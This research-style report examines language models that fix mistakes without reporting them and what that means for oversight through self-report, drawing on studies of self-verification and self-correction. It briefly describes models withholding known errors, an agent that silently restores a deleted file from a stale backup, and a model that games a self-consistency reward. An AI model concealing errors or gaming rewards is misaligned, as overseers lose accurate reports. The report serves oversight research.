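# Models that repair mistakes they cannot report, and what this means for oversight by self-report

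## What does it mean for a model to repair a mistake it cannot report?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes correct a mistake without mentioning it in anything they write. People who supervise these models often rely on the models' own statements to learn what went wrong. If a model can correct an error that it does not or cannot mention, those statements are an incomplete record.

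In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a school arithmetic problem to R1-32B, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model had to work out her daily earnings. The researchers planted a false sum, 3 + 4 = 6, near the start of the model's written reasoning. The model subtracted 6 from 16, got 10 eggs and ended its reasoning at $20 a day. Then, in its answer to the user, it reworked the problem with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct figure, $18. It never mentioned that it had replaced 6 with 7, or that $18 contradicted the $20 a few lines earlier.

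### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each one after processing all the text so far, including the question. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its working before it answers. Given a question q, it writes this working, called the chain of thought c, and then the answer a. In the duck problem, c ends on a wrong total, but a is right.

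In both stages, the model produces its written words from hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. The words carry only part of the information in those numbers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can reason without writing the reasoning down, and that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. A chain of thought is therefore a partial record of the model's reasoning even when nothing has gone wrong.

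The original 3 and 4 were still in the question when R1-32B began its answer, so the model could have simply added them again and reached $18 without ever comparing 7 with 6. Phan and colleagues tested this explanation and rejected it, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that a model that fixes an error has noticed it.

### Four abilities that can come apart

Error detection means telling that an output contains an error. A model can show this with a verdict of "wrong", a low score, or a preference for a different answer. Error localisation means saying where the error lies. ProcessBench, a collection of worked mathematics solutions with human annotations, tests this by asking the model for the number of the faulty step, or −1 if there is none. Repair means replacing a wrong step or answer with a right one, whether or not the model says that anything was wrong. A report is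 a statement by the model, prompted or volunteered, that something it did was or may be wrong.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured three of the four separately. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions. It was then shown each answer, judged it correct or incorrect, and answered again. It wrote no chain of thought and always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a better second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma judged 68% of its wrong answers correct. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect, but also 27% of those it had judged correct. Only about 28 to 40% of the changes produced a right answer, whichever verdict came before.

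Crossing repair with report gives four outcomes for a real error, each with an example from these two papers:

| | The model reports the error | The model does not report the error |
|---|---|---|
| **The model repairs it** | R1-32B stops at "$3 + $2 = $6" in a lemonade problem, writes that the sum is $5, and corrects the final answer to $15 | R1-32B reasons its way to $20 in the duck problem, then answers $18 without comment |
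| **The model does not repair it** | Gemma judges its own trivia answer incorrect, then gives another wrong one | R1-32B accepts 5 × 8 = 30 in a problem about pocket money and declares its answer correct |

In the pocket-money problem, a girl receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the task is to find how much she started with. R1-32B took the total allowance to be $30 instead of $40, so it answered $70 instead of $60. It checked its work by adding $70 to $30 and confirming that the total was $100. Any figure for the allowance would have passed this check, because the model had calculated the starting amount by subtracting that figure from $100.

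Gemma's figures imply that, out of every 100 wrong first answers, the model flagged and fixed roughly 9 to 12 and flagged another 20 or so without fixing them. Silent repair, in which it fixed an answer it had just called correct, was the rarest outcome, at roughly 5 to 7. The most common outcome by far, at 60-odd, was an error it neither flagged nor fixed. Gemma 3 and R1-32B are small by the standards of late 2026, and the proportions may well differ in stronger models.

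### Three readings of "cannot report"

A model that fixes an error without mentioning it may be in any of three situations, and its text can look the same in all three.

One reason a model may be unable to report a mistake it repairs is lack of access. Some part of the computation corrects the error, but no information about the correction reaches the part that produces statements. Asking more insistently does not help, and rewarding candour helps only if the training also builds the missing connection. An overseer needs another source of information, such as an independent check of the answer or a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property like "this answer is wrong" from the model's hidden states.

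It is a milder problem when a model has the information to report a mistake but isn't disposed to do so. A user who wants to know Janet's earnings hasn't asked for a list of mistakes, and training that rewards only a right final answer doesn't encourage the model to supply one. The remedy is to ask the model about its mistakes or to reward it for reporting them. There is some evidence that asking works. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors (systems that look for problems in a model's behaviour) did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitors the reasoning it wrote in response.

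The third possibility is withholding, in which the model could report the error but conceals it, for instance because training has rewarded outputs that look flawless. Direct questions are least useful in this case because the model's answers may be untrue, and penalties for admitted errors could make the concealment worse. An overseer needs evidence that the model does not control and incentives that do not penalize it for admitting errors.

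The duck problem cannot settle which of these applies, because nobody asked R1-32B whether its reasoning contained a mistake. Strictly, the case shows a model that *did not* report. Gemma is a better test, since it had to give a verdict, but even a direct verdict mixes what a model can tell with what it tends to say. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of right answers that the model calls right (98% for Gemma) and F the share of wrong answers that it calls right (68%). Writing z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, sensitivity and bias are

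d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A d′ of zero means that the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and a negative c means that it is biased towards answering "right". Kumaran and colleagues obtained d′ = 1.67 and c = −1.34 for Gemma's judgments of its own answers, so it could tell right from wrong fairly well but was strongly biased towards "right". When Gemma judged answers it had not produced, the bias shrank to −0.78 for plausible wrong answers and −0.14 for absurd ones. Those answers were also easier to reject, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of authorship. Still, at least part of Gemma's failure to flag errors seems to come from this bias, which a different prompt or a stricter threshold might offset.

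### The same separation in people

People also correct errors that they do not report. In the antisaccade task, a spot flashes on one side of a screen and the participant has to look to the opposite side. People often look at the flash first by reflex. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, tracked the eyes of 15 students, who pressed a key whenever they thought they had made this mistake. The students made an error and reported it on 7.4% of trials, and made one without reporting it on another 11.2%. Their eyes then moved to the correct side after about 97% of all errors, and did so sooner when the students did not report the error (after 200 milliseconds on average, against 314 when they did).

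*Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, a later study using the same task, found a larger difference. Participants noticed about half of their errors and corrected 93.1% of the unnoticed ones, compared with 63.5% of the noticed ones.

The students in the 2001 experiment were more cautious after errors they had reported, slowing down on the next trial, but not after errors they had not reported. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found an early electrical signal of similar size after both kinds of error, followed by a later one that was much stronger after reported errors. They took this as evidence for two separate monitoring processes. Researchers disagree about what the early signal means, though the eye-movement results don't depend on the answer. A 2013 review, *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*,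 challenged the view that the brain registers errors people are unaware of. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that people can become aware of an error without the early signal, and concluded that the two signals belong to independent systems.

In a second example, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists copy words while a program sometimes inserted an error into a correctly typed word on the screen and sometimes corrected a real error (published in *Science*; described in Medical Xpress, 2010). The typists tended to believe the screen, taking the blame for inserted errors and the credit for corrected ones. But their keystrokes slowed after real errors and not after inserted ones.

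These experiments show that people can correct errors they don't report, without any intent to deceive. They are not evidence about how language models work, although Kumaran and colleagues borrowed their framework from research on human confidence. The students had only a yes-or-no key, so some "unperceived" errors may have been ones that they half noticed and chose not to report. The same ambiguity affects the work on models.

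### Oversight that relies on what the model says

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of a system as how well people can tell, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The primer lists mistakes first among the things that overseers may need to detect. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A model's own statements are among the easiest evidence to collect, because collecting them requires no access to hidden states and no second expert.

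Self-report oversight is any arrangement in which people learn of a model's errors or misconduct from the model's own statements. Its several forms all rely on the assumption that a model able to fix an error can also name it. This assumption is natural because a person who crosses out a 6 and writes a 7 can usually say what was wrong with the 6.

The simplest form of oversight by self-report is to ask the model "is this right?" This assumes that whatever would lead the model to revise an answer will also change its verdict, which was false for the wrong answers that Gemma endorsed and then changed. Gemma's rates also imply that a "no" is much more informative than a "yes". When Gemma said "no", the answer was wrong about 84% of the time, but a "yes" raised the chance that the answer was right only from 75.5% to about 82%.

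Stated confidence replaces the verdict with a number, on the assumption that the number draws on everything the model has computed about its answer. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Gemma, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 74% of the time (an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing). Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe on the hidden states just after the answer predicted the model's later verdict better than its stated confidence did, so the number conveyed only part of the available information.

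Self-critique requires a model to locate an error and describe it, as well as detect it. Phan and colleagues give examples of models missing a real error or reporting a false one in solutions they had not written themselves. R1-32B approved a calculation of a worker's pay after checking that the multiplication was correct, but the calculation used five days when the problem specified an entire week. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, rejected a correct solution because it found an error that was not there. An overseer who acts on critiques has to allow for false reports as well as missing ones.

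To ask for help, a model has to speak up unprompted, in the middle of a task and before the damage spreads. If the process that corrects errors does not pass information to the process that decides when to stop and ask, the model will keep working through problems that a person would have wanted to hear about.

People often read an AI agent's end-of-task report, the summary it writes after a long job, instead of the full log. They assume the agent will report any problem it dealt with along the way. An omission can matter even if the final result looks right. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file, restores it from last week's backup, and finishes the job. The folder looks complete, but a week of someone's edits is gone, and the agent reported neither the deletion nor the restoration.

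Finally, confessions are separate statements in which a model admits to errors or misconduct after giving its answer. Developers train the model to confess by rewarding admissions, which targets its disposition to admit what it did. This training assumes that the model already has access to what it is supposed to admit.

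## Is checking an answer easier for a model than producing it?

Oversight by self-report depends on a model's ability to judge its own work, and many researchers have expected this to be easier than producing the work. A person can check a finished sudoku in a minute, even if solving it would take them an hour. If the same holds for language models, a model that can solve a problem should have little trouble checking a solution, and its judgments should be at least as reliable as its answers.

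### Why the intuition from puzzles may not carry over

Computer science has a precise version of the sudoku example. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. You can check a proposed route by following it and confirming that every link exists and every point is visited once. Finding a route is much harder, because the time every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP, and the class of problems that can be solved quickly P. Most believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

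This contrast concerns the best possible procedures for producing and checking an answer. A neural network uses whatever procedure it learned in training, and training on solutions may not teach it a good way to check them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, had each model score its own solutions, and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the high-scoring ones. Alibaba's largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although the rules for checking a four-by-four grid are trivial. Most of the models could usefully check their own answers to school mathematics problems. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but very few checked sudokus.

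The two skills can also separate in the direction that the intuition predicts. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to prefer Hamiltonian cycles to other orderings of the same points. It ranked the true cycle higher in 99.3% of test pairs but could not generate a single correct cycle. The researchers scored each answer y to a prompt x by how much training had changed its probability:

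r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. They proved that a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if its chance of producing a right answer has grown by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). If that factor is 10 and the original model would find a cycle once in a billion attempts, the trained model may be a perfect checker and still succeed only once in 100 million.

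### The generation-verification gap

Researchers call the difference between the two skills the generation-verification gap. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define it with two accuracies. For a question x with right answer y*, a model θ generates n candidate answers and a verifier f picks one of them. Then

Acc_gen(θ) = E[1(y = y*)]

Acc_ver(θ, n) = E[1(f(x, {y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ⁿ⁾}) = y*)],

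where E is an average over questions and generated answers, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The gap is Acc_ver − Acc_gen. It is positive if picking among n candidates gives a right answer more often than generating one answer and keeping it.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time (Acc_gen = 0.40) and generates two independent answers. It then checks each one, approving 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, the rates Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma. It picks the answer it approves, or picks at random if it approves both or neither. When one answer is right and the other wrong, it approves only the right one 31% of the time (0.98 × 0.32) and only the wrong one 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.68). The other 67% of the time it picks at random and is right half the time, so it picks the right answer in about 65% of such pairs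 overall.

| The two answers | How often | Chance of picking a right one | Contribution to Acc_ver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.16 | 1 | 0.160 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.312 |
| Both wrong | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.472 |

The gap is 0.472 − 0.40, or 7.2 percentage points. A perfect verifier would reach 0.64 and a coin alone would stay at 0.40.

Song and colleagues define the gap in a related way, as the rise in average quality when the verifier filters or reweights many answers. They also divide the gap by the room left for improvement, since a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. With some ways of asking for a verdict, this relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in a model's initial training. The smallest models mostly had no gap.

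### Choosing an answer is different from flagging one

The verifier in the example approves more than two-thirds of wrong answers, but it is still useful for choosing between answers. Choosing well requires only sensitivity, the ability to score right answers higher than wrong ones. Flagging a wrong answer on its own also depends on the model's bias towards "right". A model that gave every right answer 10 out of 10 and every wrong answer 9 would choose perfectly, but an overseer who treated 9 as a pass would never learn of an error. Such generous scoring is common. When Song and colleagues had models rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

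Choosing also gives no warning when every candidate is wrong, which happens 36% of the time in the example. It works only when the candidates differ. Without random sampling, two of Gemma's attempts at the same trivia question would have been identical, so its gap would have been zero, even though it flagged about a third of its errors.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. Gemma, however, was fairly good at telling its right trivia answers from its wrong ones. The models and questions differ, but the results may also differ partly because Gemma was judging answers across different questions. A model can do well at that by recognising which questions are obscure. This helps an overseer decide which answers to double-check, but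 it does not help the model choose between two answers to the same obscure question.

A positive gap doesn't require a verifier that looks for mistakes. Shafayat and colleagues used majority voting, in which the most common of a model's answers counts as the right one, and found a positive gap on three sets of competition mathematics problems. They then trained a model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer. At first its accuracy rose about as fast as in training with an answer key. On the hardest training set, accuracy later collapsed while agreement rose sharply. By step 1,200 the model was answering "1" to every problem, along with incoherent text. Because its answers always agreed, majority voting could no longer reveal errors.

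### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to state clearly what these gaps mean for oversight, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They were concerned about models that can tell that an output is flawed but cannot explain the flaw to the people evaluating it. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, say whether a summary contained a flaw, critique it, judge whether a critique was helpful, and rewrite the summary. In one example, the passage was a story told by a character in the video game Minecraft, and the summary placed it in "a medieval kingdom". The critique was that the summary should mention the video game setting. Each model learned all of these tasks together, so a difference between its scores on two tasks could not come from one model knowing more than another.

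The researchers also used four artificial tasks in which a program could check both answers and critiques. These were adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, answering reading-comprehension questions from the RACE collection, and solving 3-SAT problems, which means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

They put three abilities on a common scale by measuring the quality of the answers each one produces:

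- G (generation) is the average quality of a single answer.
- D (discrimination) is the quality when the model generates two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed. The score is Pr(Yes) / [Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)], using the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the answer has a flaw.
- C (critique) is the quality when the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how valid and how severe each critique is, and the answer with the milder critique wins.

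The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G and the CD gap is D − C. Both candidates answer the same question, so a model gets no credit for recognising that a question is difficult. The CD gap is the closest of the three to repair without report, because a positive value suggests that the model has information about flaws that does not appear in its critiques.

Saunders and colleagues found that discrimination (D) and critique (C) exceeded generation (G) whenever the models could do the task at all. Discrimination was ahead of critique (a positive CD gap) for summaries and 3-SAT, but behind it for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap stayed roughly constant across five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. According to OpenAI's public summary of the work,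 *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. But discrimination improved too, so critique never caught up with it.

Even so, the critiques helped human evaluators find about 50% more flaws. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, evaluators caught 45% of the planted flaws with the critiques and 27% without them. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an Alignment Forum post sharing the results, a former colleague of the team called this kind of assistance "a critical step" in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful AI systems.

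The CD gap is only an indirect measure of the flaws a model can detect but leaves out, because two things can distort it in opposite directions. A model might rate a summary as flawed because it recognises the style of a careless writer, which would widen the gap even though there is no specific flaw for it to report. C also includes help from a person who throws out bad critiques, so a model can score well by guessing at flaws. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this explains the negative gaps. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary instead of one raised C, though C still seemed to fall short of D.

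Later work has shown that discrimination depends heavily on training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that explicit practice in checking made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and that the skill extended to another model's solutions. This raises D but does not necessarily raise C, since a model can learn to give the right verdict without learning to describe the flaw.

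### The generative AI paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that the usual direction reverses in an important sense: models produce expert-looking work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. Their hypothesis compares models with people. Let g be performance at generating answers to a task t and u performance at understanding them. Then

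g(human, t) = g(model, t)  ⟹  u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

so that a person who generates answers as well as the model should understand them better by more than some margin ε.

To test understanding, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 select the right answer from several options. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models was better than people at generating answers but worse than people at selecting them, and on seven datasets this was true of both models. In a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were clearly off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. In another test, the models answered questions about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

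These results do not show that models are worse at checking than at generating in absolute terms. A model could select right answers more often than it generates them and still fit the hypothesis, as long as people of equal generating skill select even better. Generation and selection were also scored differently. Crowd workers judged whether a generated answer was acceptable, while selection had one designated right option. People did answer the questions about the models' text, but the researchers assumed, without testing, that people would do nearly perfectly on text they had written themselves. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The point about subtle alternatives remains more relevant, because a model's own mistakes are usually plausible.

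### Facts learned well enough to recognise

For factual knowledge, the gap between checking an answer and producing it depends on how often a model has trained on the fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this factual gap from computational gaps, such as in solving sudoku, and aesthetic ones, such as recognising great prose that one could not write. They invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them, testing the models as they learned. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. With enough training the gap usually closed, but further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the ability to state a fact faded faster than the ability to confirm it.

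Commercial models followed the same sequence. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and models from Google's Gemini 3 family about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor confirm the most obscure facts, could confirm but not reliably state better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. At these rates, if two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model, asked about each claim separately, would accept only the right claim about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

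When the researchers changed a fact by retraining the models on a new answer, the models gave it instead of the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both, because nothing in the training had indicated that the old answer was wrong. A person who saw only the new answers would assume that the models no longer accepted the old ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker version of this with weekly music charts: they were more likely to accept a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten.

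### Which errors a checker catches

On reasoning problems, how well a model checks a solution depends on the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that wrote the solution, and the strength of the checker. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated these factors by having 15 models check one another's solutions to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They recorded how often each checker accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones.

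As problems got harder, checkers accepted fewer right solutions, but their rejection of wrong ones showed no consistent trend. They accepted fewer right solutions because they tend to check by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, so a checker that gets its own solution wrong will reject a right one. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. Solving the problem again removes much of the advantage that checking has in sudoku, where you can see that a row contains two 3s without solving the puzzle.

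The strength of the model that wrote the solution mainly affected the second rate. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong ones more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Each later step therefore looks fine.

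A stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard verbal reasoning some checkers did worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues used models that are now well out of date, and newer checkers will do better on the same problems. But newer models also write the solutions, and the errors in those solutions are likely to be harder to catch.

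When a model checks its own work, its writing and checking improve together, but they also share habits. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking by a model from a different family often helped more than self-checking. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on difficult open-ended mathematics, gives more ambiguous evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct responses but only 85% of GPT-5's, and it was worse at catching errors in its own work than in the work of the other two models tested. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been harder for any model to spot.

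### What a gap implies for a model's reports

A positive gap is evidence that a model's outputs carry some information about which of its answers are better. An overseer can use this information without any report, by generating several answers and keeping the preferred one. A useful report also requires a sensible threshold for saying "wrong", and usually the ability to locate the error and describe it. Acting on verdicts with a poor threshold can do harm. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a model revised whatever it judged wrong, and the revisions spoiled more right answers than they repaired wrong ones.

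Where the gap is zero or negative, an overseer should not use the model's verdicts to choose between its answers. The model may still have information about its errors, because the result depends on how people ask for a verdict. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking gave only weakly related scores, and that keeping only answers that passed several kinds of check usually worked better than relying on one kind.

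Neither result shows whether the model can repair its mistakes. The gap compares a first answer with a choice among answers, whereas repair requires the model to improve on what it has already written. *CriticEval* (2024), a test of models as critics, comes closer because it scores correction and written feedback separately. The models averaged 7.1 for corrected answers, 4.9 for feedback on a single answer and 4.6 for comparisons of two answers. We would expect this pattern if models can fix more than they can explain, but scores for corrected answers and critiques measure different things, so the ranking is only suggestive.

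## Do models fix errors that they fail to point out when asked?

In most experiments on self-correction, a model answers a question, researchers ask it to review its answer, and it answers again. In some, models fixed errors that they had not flagged when asked. But a repair does not prove that the model detected the error, because it may have just solved the problem again.

### Self-correction without outside help

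In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no help from people, tools or an answer key. The model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of writing a review of its answer and answering again with the review in its context.

On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of revision, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its GSM8K answers, but it introduced more errors than it fixed.

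Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these papers had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, fixing 57% of its wrong answers. This is weaker evidence of self-correction than it looks, because random guessing with the key would do nearly as well. Each question has five options, so guessing a new option each round until the key confirmed it would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds.

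Other gains from self-correction came from poor instructions in the first prompt. In one published experiment, a model had to write text using a list of given words, and self-correction raised its score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. One example is naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Models revised their answers well when they had reliable feedback, such as the result of running code. Kamoi and colleagues therefore concluded that the bottleneck was producing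 the feedback, which in this report's terms means that models could repair errors but could not detect or locate them.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four of the puzzles, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth, bracket matching.

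In one example, PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but its final answer listed all four words in the right order without mentioning the omission.

Tyen and colleagues tested whether five models could find mistakes by asking them to give the number of the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 53% correct, while GPT-3.5 got about 15%. The human annotators, who had no special expertise, agreed with one another almost perfectly.

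To test repair, the researchers deleted the first wrong step and had PaLM 2 write a different one and carry on from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. PaLM 2 fixed 24% of its wrong answers in word sorting, although it found at most 11% of the mistakes when asked.

In the paper's experiment, PaLM 2 wrote a replacement for a faulty step without seeing the original or being told that it had made a mistake. This differs from the paper's title, which suggests that a model can correct a mistake once somebody points it out. PaLM 2 could often do the step properly on another attempt, but the results do not show that it could have explained what was wrong with the first one.

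Newer models are much better at locating these mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found the first wrong step in 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the puzzle, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. Training a model to reason seems to help more on some puzzles than others. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 51% on word sorting and the ordinary version 3%, but both scored 76% on arithmetic. All these models were checking PaLM 2's work, so their scores may not carry over to their own mistakes.

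### A model that fixed more errors than it flagged

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and they produced 346 wrong solutions in total. Li showed each wrong solution to the model that had written it and asked whether it was correct. In separate prompts, Li asked the model to check and correct the solution, once without a hint and once with a hint about where the error was.

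| Model | Wrong solutions | Flagged as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, flagged 15 errors when asked directly and corrected 43, so at least 28 of its corrections were to solutions it had not flagged. GPT-3.5, by contrast, flagged at least 92 errors that it then failed to correct.

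Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate of the three models and corrected the smallest share of its errors. But it made only 30 errors, and the uncertainty interval for its correction rate (6% to 35%) covers most of the range for the other two. Also, the models themselves classified the errors as deep or shallow.

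GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected fewer errors when Li gave them hints about where the error was. This appears to contradict Tyen and colleagues, but the results are compatible if accurate locations help and inaccurate ones hurt. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat went from 5 corrections to 8. Tyen and colleagues knew where the mistake was and removed it, whereas Li's hints were the models' own guesses and the faulty solution stayed in the prompt. Li suggests that a wrong guess sends the model to re-examine a sound step, and that even a right one may keep it tied to the reasoning that failed. Li doesn't report how accurate the guesses were, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

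### How many errors would a fresh attempt fix?

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions and got 30 wrong. We ask it to find and correct its errors, but it solves every problem again from scratch instead. This fixes 30% of the wrong answers, or 9, and breaks 10% of the right ones, or 7. Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, and anyone who looked only at the 30 wrong answers would see a respectable repair rate of 30%, even though the model detected no errors.

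*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) gives names to the two rates involved. The confidence level, CL, is the share of right answers that are still right after revision, and the critique score, CS, is the share of wrong answers that become right. If Acc₁ and Acc₂ are the accuracies before and after,

Acc₂ = Acc₁ × CL + (1 − Acc₁) × CS = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.72.

The model in the example earns a critique score of 30% without critiquing anything.

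A model that changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones may still be just re-solving the questions. In the example, the model changes at least 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. Wrong answers tend to come from questions on which the model is unreliable, so a second attempt is more likely to differ from the first.

Claude 3 Haiku's correction rate of 29% is about what this kind of re-solving could produce. Li's results for repeated attempts also fit. With up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 61% of its errors and GPT-3.5 corrected 68%. Three independent attempts at their single-round rates would have fixed 64% and 61%. DeepSeek-Chat reached only 20%, compared with a predicted 42%, so it was probably repeating the same errors. Li set the models to always choose the most probable next token, which rules out random variation,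 but the request to check the solution is a different prompt from the original question and can lead to different reasoning. Li also suspects that some models correct errors "accidentally" by solving the problem again.

A good experiment therefore needs a control in which the model tries again without seeing its first answer. Tyen and colleagues ran a similar control by restarting PaLM 2 from randomly chosen steps. This fixed 5% to 22% of the wrong answers, about 30% to 60% as many as restarting from the true mistake. Some random restarts will have landed at or before the mistake by luck, but a good part of the apparent skill at correction still came from trying again.

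Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems, and accuracy after nine responses was 83.0%. A majority vote over nine separate responses, without discussion, gave 88.2%.

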